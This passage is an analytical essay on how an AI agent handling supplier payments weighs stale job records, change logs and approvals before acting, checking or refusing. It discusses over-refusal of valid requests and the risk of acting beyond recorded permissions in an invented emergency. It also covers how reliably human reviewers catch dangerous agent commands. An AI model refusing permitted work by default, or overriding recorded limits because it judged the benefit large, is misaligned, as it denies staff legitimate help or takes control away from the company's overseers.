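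The result is sensitive to both assumptions. The table shows how the probability that Dana still has the post changes with how long ago someone confirmed her title and how much more likely the new sign is if she has moved than if she hasn't.

| Title last confirmed | No sign of a move | Sign 5 times likelier | Sign 20 times likelier | Sign 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days ago | 96% | 83% | 55% | 20% |
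| One year ago | 85% | 53% | 22% | 5% |
| Two years ago | 72% | 34% | 12% | 3% |

Weak evidence against a job title recorded two years ago leaves the agent with more doubt than fairly strong evidence against one recorded recently. The agent therefore has to consider the age of the record as well as the strength of the new evidence.

These probabilities are about Dana's post, which only partly determines her authority. The company might have asked her to keep handling bank details during a handover, or it might have changed the rule while she was still in the job.

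A company can estimate the factor of 20 instead of guessing it. It can count how many of the people who moved in past years had such an entry within 90 days, then do the same for people who stayed. This requires a record of who moved and when.

### What change logs add

A change log lists every change to a set of records, with the new value and the time. Kern, who calls these "transaction logs", gives an invented example in which John Doe becomes a reviewer. The log shows that his staff record was created on February 3, 2025, and the reviewer role on February 4. A new entry marked him as an expert on February 5, and he was assigned the role on February 6. The current records would show only that he is an expert and a reviewer. The order and timing of the changes suggest that he got the role because he had become an expert.

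Each log entry consists of an attribute *a*, a value *v* and a time *t*. An agent with the full log could reconstruct what Dana's record contained on any date by applying or reversing entries one at a time. Kern argues that companies can easily obtain these logs because regulations already require them to track when and how employees received their rights, and commercial identity systems keep detailed histories to meet that requirement.

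Even after the current records have drifted, the log still shows what each person's record contained at hiring, before leftover permissions could build up. If nine of the last ten people who joined as accounts payable managers received the bank-details permission in their first week, it probably belongs to the job. If Dana had received hers in her third year, in a week when a colleague was ill, it would look more like temporary cover that nobody ended. Kern assumes that newcomers get everything they need soon after their records appear. This isn't always true, so a permission missing in someone's first week proves little.

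Even when nobody has updated a person's title, the log may show a job change as a new department or cost centre, or as a cluster of permissions gained and lost within a few days. Dana's title might be unchanged while the log shows that her cost centre changed 88 days ago and that she received five purchasing permissions the same week. That would be much stronger evidence than the project entry.

The log is more useful for finding excessive permissions than missing ones. Kern gives the example of a permission for external IT staff. When an external worker moves from marketing to IT, the log records only the change of department, because the person was already external. Someone studying such moves would learn that the permission depends on being in IT, and could flag anyone outside IT who has it. They couldn't conclude that everyone in IT should have it, because the log never showed that the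 person also had to be external. For the same reason, an agent can more easily learn from the log that Dana no longer fits the usual pattern than that Omar fits all of it.

Kern expects removals in the log to be more reliable than grants, as in access reviews. Removals are also rarer, so there may be too few to learn much from.

Kern and colleagues tried the method on data from a large maker of pharmaceutical technology, with 35,559 identities and 13,801 roles. They selected the log entries for job changes and ran an algorithm that turns frequent combinations into if-then rules, such as "if these two facts about a person become true, the person gets this role". They found 1,157 role assignments that contradicted 20 rules, each of which held in at least 95% of the cases that met its conditions.

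Specialists at the company found the rules they reviewed plausible. They checked some of the 1,157 assignments and agreed that some were probably excessive. Checking all 1,157 would have taken too much work, so there is no final count of true errors.

The 0.95 can't replace that count. A rule that holds in 95% of cases has exceptions in the other 5%, and all of them might be legitimate. If 1,000 people met a rule's conditions, 50 could be exceptions without a single error. The 1,157 contradictions average about 58 per rule, and they could come mostly from mistakes or mostly from people having unusual jobs. They involve at most 3.3% of the identities, but the true error rate could be higher because the 20 rules cover only a few of the company's 13,801 roles.

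Rules of this kind also describe what administrators usually did. If administrators had always let people keep a certain role when they changed jobs, the algorithm would have learned that this was normal. An agent that finds Dana is an exception to such a rule has good reason to investigate further, but not yet to refuse her.

### Three systems with one source

Suppose Omar says he has a new job, but the company directory, the email address book and the payments system all list him in his old department. In the typical arrangement that Kern describes, a central identity system gathers data about people from sources such as the HR database and passes any changes on to the applications. The three listings are then not independent evidence against Omar's claim, because all three will be wrong if HR has not entered his move.

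Double counting can badly distort the agent's estimate. Suppose the agent starts at even odds on whether Omar has the post, and that department listings are still out of date for one in five people who have recently moved but correct for everyone who hasn't. The old listing is then five times likelier if Omar hasn't moved, so seeing it lowers the probability that he has the post from 50% to 17%. An agent that treated the three systems as independent would multiply 5 by 5 by 5 and end up below 1%. The right answer is still 17%, because the agent could have predicted the other two listings from the first.

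At 17% an agent has reason to ask the finance director. At 1% it would probably turn Omar away.

Identical mistakes can reveal a common source. If three systems misspell Omar's surname the same way, they almost certainly copied it. The pharmaceutical company's two identity systems each logged the changes they detected, so an agent that found the same change in both logs could easily have mistaken one event for two.

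Copies of a record become informative when they differ. If the payments system already shows Omar in accounts payable and the directory doesn't, the most likely explanation is that HR has entered the move and the directory hasn't been updated, so the directory's old value counts for almost nothing. *Determining the currency of data* formally models this kind of problem for a database that holds several values for the same person, all correct once but often without reliable dates. The model uses simple constraints to work out which value is newer. It also tracks which values came from another source, so that an ordering known there carries over. A constraint for Dana might be that a record listing accounts payable as her previous post must be newer than one listing it as her current post, which would let the agent order the two even if neither had a date.

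### Signals the requester can write

A claim is evidence only to the extent that people make it more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose 90% of real accounts payable managers put the title in their email signature, and 3% of honest people who don't have the job do so by mistake, as Dana does. Among honest people, those who have the job are then 30 times as likely to use the title as those who don't. But a fraudster will always use it. If one in ten of the unauthorized people asking to change bank details is dishonest, this ratio falls from 30 to about 7. If half are, it falls below 2.

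A signature can be good evidence that a request for last month's invoice totals is legitimate, but nearly worthless when the request is to change an account number, because a fraudster has more to gain from that change.

*Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranks facts by their source. In its examples, self-reported information gets the lowest level of confidence and information from the original source gets the highest. The guide adds that only the security office should set a person's security clearance, and that people should not be able to alter their own. The same goes for facts about the thing a person wants to use. If Dana could enter herself as the owner of the supplier file, an agent that asked the owner for confirmation would only be asking Dana.

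Requesters can also influence records indirectly. Someone might update their job title through an HR self-service page or ask a colleague to open a ticket in their name. The change log helps if it shows who made each entry. A ticket that Omar's director assigned to him on Monday is much stronger evidence of his authority than one he opened himself an hour before making his request.

A requester's claim is more credible when they gain nothing by making it. If Dana mentions that she moved to procurement in the spring, the agent can take that as strong evidence that she has left her old post. A claim is also useful when someone else can confirm its details. If a requester says, "The finance director announced my appointment on the 3rd," the agent can look for that message, and a liar would risk being caught.

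### Why use shows habit and not right

When an access log shows that the system allowed an action, that result comes from the same permission settings the agent is trying to check. If Dana has changed bank details 40 times since her move, the log contains 40 approvals, all because nobody removed her permission. Frequent use can make the permission look justified, but counting the permission and her successful use of it as separate signals is also double counting.

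The log does show that Dana regularly handles this work, perhaps because suppliers still write to her and she finds it quicker to help. This habit bears on her authority only if someone like the finance director knew about it and let it continue.

An agent can learn more from a change in the pattern of use than from the amount of use. If Dana's changes stopped 90 days ago and the system began rejecting Omar's attempts the same week, they have probably swapped duties. Either fact alone would be weak evidence, since Dana could have been on holiday and Omar could have been clicking on the wrong menu.

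Some security software detects unusual behaviour, such as a burst of requests within a few minutes, and withdraws the permissions involved. Kern points out that this is an emergency response to a threat, not a finding that the permissions were excessive. If Omar lost access that way after a busy morning, the agent shouldn't treat the loss like a reviewer's decision.

### Attaching a date and a source to each fact

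To do any of this, an agent needs to know where a fact came from and when somebody last checked it. Information of this sort about a recorded fact is called attribute metadata. Grassi, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Metadata*, another NIST publication, propose 15 items that one organization could send along with a fact about a person when another organization has to decide on access. Several would help with Dana and Omar:

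- the origin, which is whoever first created the value
- the pedigree, which shows whether the value came directly from the authoritative source, from somewhere else, from the person concerned, or from an inference
- who verified it, and by what method
- the dates of the last verification and the last refresh
- an expiration date

The two dates in that list are easy to confuse. The verification date is when somebody last confirmed the value, and the refresh date is when the system last updated its copy. If the directory copies its data from HR every night, Dana's title has a refresh date of last night, although nobody has checked it for 90 days. Using the refresh date in the ageing formula would give a probability of more than 99.9% that her title is right.

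Grassi and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an Army employee named Monique, who wants to open classified documents on an Air Force system. Without metadata, the Air Force would learn only that her clearance is "Secret". With metadata, the system can require that the clearance came from a part of the Defense Department and that somebody verified it against an authoritative database within the last six months. Monique's clearance was verified three weeks earlier. Dana's company could make a similar rule for anyone who changes bank details, though it would want a much shorter time limit.

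A company could combine these items into the kind of confidence score that Hu and colleagues recommend, but a single number can hide a problem with one of them. Dana's title comes from HR, the official source, over a secure connection, so it could easily get a high score despite its one problem, its age. An agent should have the separate items as well as the score.

NIST made the scheme optional and described it as a draft for organizations to try out, so many companies will have nothing like it. An agent can recover some of the same information from change logs, which record when a value last changed and sometimes who changed it. Privacy is a reason not to collect everything. Grassi and colleagues warn that the source of a fact can reveal someone's employer or health history, and they recommend weighing that risk before deciding which items to share.

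### The newest signal or the most authoritative source?

When records conflict, an agent could follow one of two simple rules. It could believe the newest record, since authority changes and a later record has had more chance to reflect the change. Or it could believe the most authoritative source, since a company makes certain people responsible for keeping certain facts, and anybody can write something down later.

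If the newest record always wins, the last person to write something controls the outcome, and a dishonest requester can arrange to be that person. Always trusting the official source is harder to manipulate, but it reproduces every delay in the official records, so the agent will refuse Omar and obey Dana until HR updates Omar's entry.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between being sure of a claim's source and being sure that the claim is true, which the second rule treats as the same thing. Someone may disagree with a credit score and still be sure which credit agency it came from. Likewise, the agent can be certain that Dana's title came from HR without being certain that it is true. An authoritative source is the right source for a fact, but its records can still be out of date.

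The right source also depends on which fact the agent is checking. Hu and colleagues note that organizations usually have several sources, with the security office responsible for clearances and HR for names. In Dana's company, HR is the best source for whether someone is still employed, while the finance director decides who runs accounts payable. The directory only records the director's decision.

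Distinguishing decisions from reports of decisions resolves most of the conflict. The agent should look for the latest decision by someone entitled to make it, and treat everything else as evidence about whether such a decision exists. The director's email appointing Omar is a decision. A directory refresh the next morning that still shows Dana is newer, but it doesn't override the email because it is only an outdated report. If the director wrote again a week later to postpone the appointment, that message would replace the first because it is a newer decision by someone entitled to make it.

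Conflicting signals are harder to weigh when the agent can find only reports. Suppose HR's record of Dana's post is two years old, and a team leader's ticket from last week assigns the bank-details work to Omar. HR is the more official source, but at the assumed rate of turnover its record has a 28% chance of being out of date even before the agent considers the ticket. The ticket deserves more weight if team leaders seldom get such assignments wrong. But if HR had confirmed the record yesterday, the ticket would more likely be a mistake or a temporary arrangement. No fixed ranking of sources gives the right answer in both cases, so the agent has to consider each report's age and source together.

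### Who decides how fresh is fresh enough

HR might consider monthly updates of job titles adequate, but they may be too infrequent for uses other than printing the staff phone list. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Rivest argued that the party relying on a piece of evidence should decide how recent it must be, because that party bears the risk if the evidence is wrong. His subject was digital certificates, which are signed electronic statements such as "this key belongs to Alice, who works here". Companies commonly dealt with outdated certificates by publishing a list of cancelled ones at regular intervals, perhaps weekly. But an electronic badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room may need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly list can't provide.

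The argument needs a small correction for the payments agent, because the agent relies on the evidence but the company loses the money if it is wrong. The evidence requirement should therefore come from whoever is responsible for supplier payments, not from HR's update schedule or the agent's own preference.

The ageing formula can convert a tolerable risk into a maximum age for a confirmation. At 15% turnover, a company that accepts a 5% chance that the requester has left the post can use a confirmation up to 115 days old. If it accepts only 1%, the limit is 23 days, and at 0.1% it is about two days. The 115-day limit might be enough for looking up an invoice, and the two-day limit for changing the account a supplier is paid into.

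Rivest also thought that the person making a request should collect the fresh evidence, because a busy server could then reply that all evidence must be at most a week old and forget about the request until the person came back. For Omar, this would mean getting a new confirmation from the finance director and bringing it to the agent. This works for certificates because the holder can't forge the issuer's signature. An ordinary forwarded email doesn't have that protection, so the agent would do better to contact the director itself. That would also spare Omar, who has done nothing wrong, the extra work caused by HR's delay.

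Rivest also preferred to rely on positive statements rather than a list of cancelled certificates, which contains only negative ones, and this preference carries over well. Dana's absence from a list of people who have lost their access shows only that nobody has added her. A dated statement that she runs accounts payable would be much better evidence, and nobody could honestly issue one 90 days after her move.

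Rivest proposed that each certificate should give three times. The issuer guarantees the statement from the first to the second and expects it to remain true until the third, after which nobody should accept it. Between the second and third times, someone with little at stake can rely on the certificate, while a more careful person can ask for a new one. The finance director could announce a temporary appointment the same way: Omar is in charge of bank details until the end of this week, probably until the end of the month, and not after that without a new message. In the third week, the agent could then let Omar correct a supplier's phone number without asking anyone, but ask the director before changing an account number. The guarantee for the first week would be useful only if the director was prepared to stand by changes Omar made that week, even after a change of mind on Wednesday.

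## When to act, check or refuse

Suppose the agent estimates a 55% chance that Dana still has authority. It can change the supplier's bank details, refuse, or check with somebody first. The best choice depends on how much each kind of mistake would harm the company.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the requester has authority. Let *A* be the average loss when the agent acts for someone who lacks it, and *R* the average loss when it refuses someone who has it. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and refusing has an expected loss of *pR*. Acting is better when the first is smaller, which means

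*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose an unauthorized change to a supplier's account costs the company $200,000 on average. This would be about right if one in ten unauthorized requests came from a fraudster who could divert $2 million before anyone noticed. Suppose also that refusing a valid request costs $1,000 in late fees and staff time. Acting is then better than refusing only if the probability that the request is authorized is above 200,000 / 201,000, or about 99.5%. At 55%, acting would lose $90,000 on average and refusing would lose $550, so an agent that can't check should refuse.

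The agent should refuse even if it has seen no sign that Dana moved. At 15% turnover a year, a title confirmed 90 days ago is 96% likely to still hold, which is too low. The agent would need a confirmation from the past 11 days.

### What a check is worth

A perfect check always reveals whether the requester has authority, so the only loss is its cost, *c*. The check is worth making if *c* is less than both (1 − *p*)*A* and *pR*. For Dana's request, the smaller of these is $550. A short call to the finance director might take $20 of time, so the agent should call.

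Now suppose Dana asks the agent to note in the supplier's file that the supplier's office closes in August. If she has no authority over the file, someone may have to spend a few minutes deleting the note.

| | Change bank details | Add a note |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from acting without authority (*A*) | $200,000 | $10 |
| Loss from wrongful refusal (*R*) | $1,000 | $40 |
| Threshold for acting | 99.5% | 20% |
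| Expected loss from acting at 55% | $90,000 | $4.50 |
| Expected loss from refusing at 55% | $550 | $22 |
| Best choice without a check | Refuse | Act |
| Most that a perfect check is worth | $550 | $4.50 |

The agent should add the note without calling anyone, even though it is no surer of Dana's authority than before. But *A* can be high even for a request that only involves reading a file. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for managing the accounts that AI systems use, points out that disclosure can be irreversible once sensitive information reaches the wrong person.

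Double counting would distort this calculation too. If Omar asks to change bank details and there is a 17% chance that he holds the post, a check is worth up to $170. An agent that treated each copy of the old listing as separate evidence would put that chance below 1%, value the check at less than $10, and skip the $20 call.

Decision theorists call the amount a question is expected to improve a decision its value of information. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate this value before each question and ask only if it exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

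One alternative was to keep asking questions until the model's confidence passed a cutoff. In one set of tests, the best cutoff was 90% when the penalty for asking was small and 50% when it was ten times larger, so a single cutoff for every request would have worked badly. The value-of-information method did worse than the best alternative at the two largest penalties, and at the largest, asking nothing would have been better. In all these tasks, the user knew the answer and had no reason to lie about it, which an agent can't assume about Dana.

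### When the answer may be wrong

Real checks make mistakes. Let *f* be the chance that a check wrongly confirms someone without authority, and *n* the chance that it wrongly rejects someone with it. An agent that follows the answer has an expected loss of

*c* + (1 − *p*)*fA* + *pnR*.

If the check costs $20 and both error rates are 1%, the loss for Dana's request is about $925, compared with $550 for refusing without checking. A "yes" would raise the agent's estimate that Dana is authorized from 55% to 99.2%, still below the 99.5% needed to act. A $20 check is worth making only if it wrongly confirms fewer than about 0.6% of unauthorized requesters.

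*CAPTURE* (2026), which is about AI agents that remember their users' preferences, analyzes a simpler case in which an answer is equally likely to be wrong either way and both mistakes do equal harm. Asking and following the answer is then worthwhile if the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm of one mistake, plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the agent's chance of being wrong without it. This rule fails for Dana's request because wrongly obeying her does 200 times as much harm as wrongly refusing her. It would make a check with a 1% error rate look like an easy choice, because the agent's own best guess is wrong 45% of the time.

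People who approve an agent's actions can be much less accurate than this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands from the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Even if they approved every safe command, their approval would be only 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. Such a weak confirmation would raise the agent's estimate for Dana from 55% to 59%.

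The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A finance director who gets one question about a supplier's bank account has more reason to read it carefully than the testers had.

### Whom to ask, and what

The agent should ask the finance director, who owns the resource, whether Dana is authorized. Asking Dana would hardly help, because she will probably say yes if she is mistaken or dishonest. The director's answer is evidence of Dana's authority, and if the company's rules let the director make exceptions, a "yes" also gives her that authority for this change, even if she didn't have it when she made the request. The remaining risks are that the director misreads the question, has no right to waive the rule about procurement staff, or isn't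 the person answering.

To reduce the last risk, the agent should use a channel that Dana doesn't control, by starting a new message to the director's address in the company's own system. Replying to an email thread that Dana forwarded, or calling a number she supplied, could let an impostor confirm the request. The manager listed in Dana's staff record is not a good substitute for the director, since that person may no longer supervise her and may have no say over supplier accounts. If the director has left, the agent first has to find out who took over. If the director made the request, someone else the company has named must confirm it.

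The agent should ask the director a specific question, such as "May Dana, who seems to have moved to procurement, change this supplier's account to the one ending 4417?" A director who sees only "Approve Dana's request?" may assume Dana still has her old job.

AI agents are not very good at choosing useful questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks with incomplete or outdated records, and a simulated colleague who knew the missing facts. In one task, a 10:00 return deadline for the first vehicle changed the best route, but a similar deadline for the second did not. The researchers valued each fact by the most the agent could lose, even with the safest plan, by not knowing it, so a fact was worth nothing if the same plan was best either way.

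The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't matter. On a group of larger tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the relevant facts even though it asked about 11 questions per task. For Dana's request, the answer to "Who decides on suppliers' bank accounts now?" is more likely to change what the agent does than the answer to "Which office does Dana work in?"

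To make the simulated colleague realistic, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the part. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The director may similarly reply "No" without mentioning that Omar now has the job. The agent should then ask who can approve the change, and pass the answer on to Dana. A refusal that directs her to the right person also does less harm if it turns out to be wrong.

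### The burden of too many questions

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each question an agent asks may therefore make the next answer less reliable. If a stream of trivial questions raised the director's rate of wrong confirmations by a tenth of a percentage point, each request like Dana's would cost the company another $90 on average, several times the cost of the call.

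Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question and acknowledged that this simplifies how people experience interruptions. A company could instead raise the penalty with each further question to the same person on the same day. After enough questions, the agent would still ask about bank details but stop asking about notes.

The agent can also combine questions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans it presents. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, the director would probably give more thought to one message about Dana's role in supplier payments than to ten separate prompts.

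*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that adding a second approver helps only if the two reviewers know different things and make relatively uncorrelated errors. If two people each wrongly approve 5% of unauthorized requests, independently of each other, both will approve only 0.25%, which is low enough for Dana's request. If the second person approves whatever the first one did, the rate stays at 5%, which is too high.

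Quick lookups should come before any of these questions. The agent might find in the change log that Dana's cost centre changed 88 days ago and lower its estimate to 1%. A perfect check would then be worth only $10, so the agent should refuse without disturbing the director.

### Waiting, and doing part of the work

The director may not answer at once. If each hour of delay costs $10 when the request is valid, then each hour adds an expected $5.50 to the cost of checking on Dana. If the call itself costs $20, the agent could wait about 96 hours before checking had a higher expected cost than refusing immediately.

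*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that suspends the agent's work, sends the decision to someone with higher authority and resumes only when that person responds. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes another design for controlling company agents, in which the operation ends or stays on hold if nobody answers the approval request.

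Treating silence that way is right for bank details but not for every request. If the director's silence carries no information, the agent should do whatever would have been best without a check. It should leave the supplier's bank details unchanged, but if it had asked about the August note and received no reply, it could add the note.

While it waits, the agent can do the harmless parts of the job, such as finding the supplier's record, comparing the new account number with the one on the latest invoice and drafting the change. Suppose this costs $1 and saves an hour if the director approves. The expected saving is $5.50, so the preparation is worthwhile. The draft has to stay where no other program will apply it.

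The agent also has to decide how early to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from 84 versions of office, programming and other software tasks, then supplied it at different points in the work. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, models that learned the goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time. The rate fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work, and to 39% after 70%, about the same as when they never learned it. Telling models very late which data to use could even do harm.

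Missing rules are the closest match to missing authority. In the programming tasks, learning a rule after 10% of the work raised success from 56% to 81%, and learning it after 90% still raised success to 68%. But an agent can rewrite a program more easily than it can recover a payment, which may be impossible. It should therefore ask about Dana's authority before its first irreversible step, and earlier if a refusal would waste a lot of work.

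In 300 sessions where models could ask for missing information, GPT-5.2 asked on its own in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the work. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three have since been superseded, so the figures may not describe current agents.

### Earlier systems that made the same choice

Access-control researchers studied a version of this problem before companies had AI agents. Many organizations keep their access rules on a central server, which every program has to contact for a decision. That takes time, and the connection can fail. One solution is to let programs make some decisions locally.

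*The Secondary and Approximate Authorization Model and its Application to Bell-LaPadula Policies* (Crampton, Leung and Beznosov, 2006) describes how to infer new access decisions from saved ones. In its security model, people and files have levels, such as "secret". People can read files at or below their own level, but can both read and write only files at exactly that level. Suppose a server has let Ann read the budget. It has also let Ben read the forecast, and both read and write the budget. Ben must be at the same level as the budget, so Ann's level is at least as high as his. A program with these saved decisions can therefore let Ann read the forecast, although the server has never processed that request.

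Crampton and colleagues called a local program "safe" if the server would also allow every request the program allows, and "consistent" if the server would also deny every request the program denies. Their program was safe and returned "undecided" when it could not infer permission. In a preliminary simulation with 100 users and 1,000 files, with 10% of the possible decisions stored, it could answer over 30% more requests than a program that only reused exact matches.

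This inference works because security levels have a strict order, but authority in a company often doesn't. With this method, one outdated approval could also support several wrong inferences.

Molloy, Dickens and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty*, allowed the local program to guess. They published a later version as *Risk-based security decisions under uncertainty* (2012). Their program learned from the server's past decisions, predicted whether it would allow a new request and estimated how uncertain the prediction was. It then chose whether to allow the request, deny it or ask the server, using four quantities:

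- *g*, the gain from allowing a valid request
- *d<sub>A</sub>*, the damage from allowing an invalid one
- *d<sub>D</sub>*, the damage from denying a valid one
- *c*, the cost of contacting the server

Allowing has an expected value of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*d<sub>A</sub>*, denying has −*pd<sub>D</sub>*, and asking has *pg* − *c*. Comparing these gives the same rule as for Dana, with *A* = *d<sub>A</sub>* and *R* = *g* + *d<sub>D</sub>*, since a wrongful refusal both causes damage and loses the gain.

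Molloy and colleagues also proposed two versions that are more cautious. One replaces *p* with a pessimistic estimate when calculating damage, so a prediction based on few examples has to meet a stricter standard. The other sets a separate limit on risk, so it can reject the choice with the highest expected value.

In tests using a company's real permissions for 852 users and 881 operations, with simulated requests, the pessimistic version cut queries to the server by as much as 75%. In a scenario with military-style costs, it also achieved almost twice the net value of the simpler methods. In another scenario, the improvement was not statistically significant. A few errors could cause large losses for a program that trusted every prediction, however uncertain.

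The researchers assumed that the server was always right and its rules never changed. In Dana's company, the server would approve her request, and a program trained on its decisions would learn to do the same. The researchers did suggest that if 10% of the server's decisions change every hour, a program could treat an hour-old decision as 90% likely to still be right. This helps when a saved copy of the server's decisions is out of date, but not when the server itself no longer reflects how the company works.

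Newer proposals have a language model make the judgement. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) bases it on both the risk of the resource and the model's own uncertainty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the calibration of such risk scores an open question, and recommends that tests report false denials, delay and the burden of approvals as well as the attacks prevented. A company would need all of these measures to estimate the full effect of refusals and checks.

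### Is authority a cost or a limit?

A critic could object that an agent shouldn't weigh authority against other losses. Suppose a factory will stop unless a supplier gets paid today, so refusing a valid request would cost $20 million. The threshold for acting then falls to just under 1%, and an agent that was 99% sure Dana had no authority would still change the account if it couldn't reach anyone to check. Few companies would want that, and a fraudster could exploit it by inventing an emergency. At the very least, the agent should take *R* from the company's own estimates and not from the requester's message.

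The rule never favours acting when *p* is zero, because *R* counts only refusals of people who have authority. If the rule also counted the benefit of paying the supplier promptly, whoever asks, it could favour a change that the agent knew the company had forbidden, provided the benefit was large enough.

Making *A* enormous doesn't solve this. The threshold would approach 100%, and since the agent is never completely certain, it would refuse everyone.

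A better reply is that the agent should first rule out anything the company's recorded rules and permissions don't allow, then use expected losses to choose among the remaining options. Checking and refusing always remain available. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) similarly lets a system proceed only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by more than the cost of a review, and a separate measure of authority reaches a minimum, however large the benefit. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to weigh most considerations together, but sets a few hard constraints on what it should never do.

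The separate risk limit that Molloy and colleagues proposed is weaker protection because it can rise with the value of the action. It also limits how much the company might lose, which is different from establishing whether the requester has the right to ask.

Recorded limits still let Dana through while the directory lists her in accounts payable, so the agent needs the 99.5% threshold to catch her.

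They also stop Omar. Suppose the agent has verified the finance director's email and is 99.9% sure that Omar has the job, but his permission hasn't arrived and the director is on a flight. The expected loss is $200 from acting and $999 from refusing. An agent that keeps to the recorded permissions has to refuse or wait, which would cost the company up to about $800 more than acting, in expectation, and Omar has to explain the delay to the supplier.

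## When a person has authority that no record shows

An agent may also wrongly turn away employees who aren't new appointees like Omar. Deputies, acting managers, people covering for a colleague on leave and staff who change departments in a reorganization can all have authority that no system shows. They get it in different ways, so an agent that finds no permission on record has to look for different evidence in each case.

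| Person | Where the authority comes from | Why no permission shows | What the agent could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New appointee | A decision by someone entitled to fill the post | The request for access is still waiting | The announcement |
| Deputy | A standing rule for when the manager is away | The system lists only the manager | The rule, and proof that the manager is away |
| Acting manager | A temporary appointment | HR keeps the permanent title on file | A message with start and end dates |
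| Person covering leave | An arrangement with the absent person's manager | Nobody files a form for two weeks' work | A rota, or the manager's confirmation |
| Employee in a reorganized department | The decision to reorganize | The access rule names the old department | The new organization chart, and colleagues who lost access the same day |

Unrecorded authority is often narrower than that of the person who normally does the job. Someone covering Omar's leave might be allowed to handle invoices but not bank details. If Omar asks a colleague to look after the supplier accounts while he is on holiday, the colleague has authority over them only if the company lets Omar delegate it.

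### What "no permission found" can mean

When the agent finds no record of Omar's permission to change bank details, the company may have decided that he shouldn't have it. But perhaps nobody has considered the question, or the finance director has approved the permission and an administrator hasn't entered it yet, or the agent is reading yesterday's copy of the records. The agent may also have searched the wrong system, since some organizations keep exceptions on a separate list.

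A decision to refuse Omar would usually leave a record, such as a rejected request, a revocation or a rule like the one that bars procurement staff. An agent that finds such a record has good reason to turn him away, but finding no record of his authority is much weaker evidence that he lacks it.

A missing permission tends to be weaker evidence that someone lacks authority when administrators are slow to update the records. Suppose 12 people a year take up posts that let them change bank details, and each makes five requests before the permission is recorded. That makes 60 valid requests. If other employees make 40 requests that they have no right to make, 60% of the requests without a recorded permission come from someone with authority. If administrators halve the delay, and this halves the number of early requests, the share falls to 43%. A company can estimate its own share by counting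 how many of the people it turned away received the permission within the next month.

### What people do without the permissions they need

In *How Users Bypass Access Control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) studied how 118 employees of a multinational company experienced its access controls. Bartsch's doctoral thesis, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (2012), describes the interviews in more detail. The interviews covered security rules in general, and 75 of the 118 employees brought up problems with authorization. Bartsch coded 540 passages, linking each problem to the causes and effects the employee described.

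Employees mentioned missing permissions that got in the way of their work 40 times and excess permissions 16 times. These counts don't measure how common either problem is, because the sample may have been partly self-selected and someone with an excess permission has little reason to complain about it. Of the 40 mentions, 26 concerned websites, such as a technical forum that the company blocked for everyone. The rule was probably too strict in those cases, whereas Omar's problem is that nobody has applied a sensible rule to him.

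People in the study mentioned getting around the controls 58 times, although they generally followed the company's rules and felt uneasy about breaking them. Sharing passwords was the most common method, with 21 mentions. Sending a document by email or on a disc, instead of getting the recipient access to it, had 12. Some teams kept spare accounts ready for temporary staff. One employee said that a permission could take months to arrive, so the advice would be, "Use somebody else's account."

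If the agent turns Omar away, he might therefore borrow Dana's login. The agent would then receive the same request from an account with the right permission, and the log would show Dana's name, making the company's records less accurate. The company should include this risk when it estimates the harm from a wrongful refusal.

Bartsch's *Exploring twisted paths* traces many authorization problems to organizational change combined with poor procedures for updating permissions. A faster procedure can create other problems, as two systems in the multinational show. To open a shared folder, an employee filled in a form that both a line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. On SharePoint, a document-sharing system, the employee clicked a link and the person responsible for that site decided alone. Employees mentioned problems with the procedure more often for shared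 folders (59 times, compared with 29 for SharePoint), but problems with the decisions more often for SharePoint (23 times, compared with nine for shared folders). One said their group had given the responsibility to whoever was best with computers. An agent that sends Omar's request to whoever answers fastest might get approval from someone with no right to give it.

### How hospitals let staff override a denial

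A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for an administrator to grant access, so many hospitals let staff override a denial and explain themselves afterwards, which is called break-the-glass or emergency access. In 2006, *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, presented a version designed for a hospital in Porto where more than 500 doctors used electronic records. The hospital wanted it to cover system errors as well as emergencies, so it would also have helped people in Omar's position.

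The details vary between hospitals, but the procedure usually has these steps:

1. The hospital decides in advance who may use the override. Some hospitals limit it to doctors.
2. A user asks for a record. The system denies access and warns that it will log any override.
3. The user chooses to continue and gives a reason. Some systems ask for the password again.
4. The system opens the record, or part of it, for a limited time.
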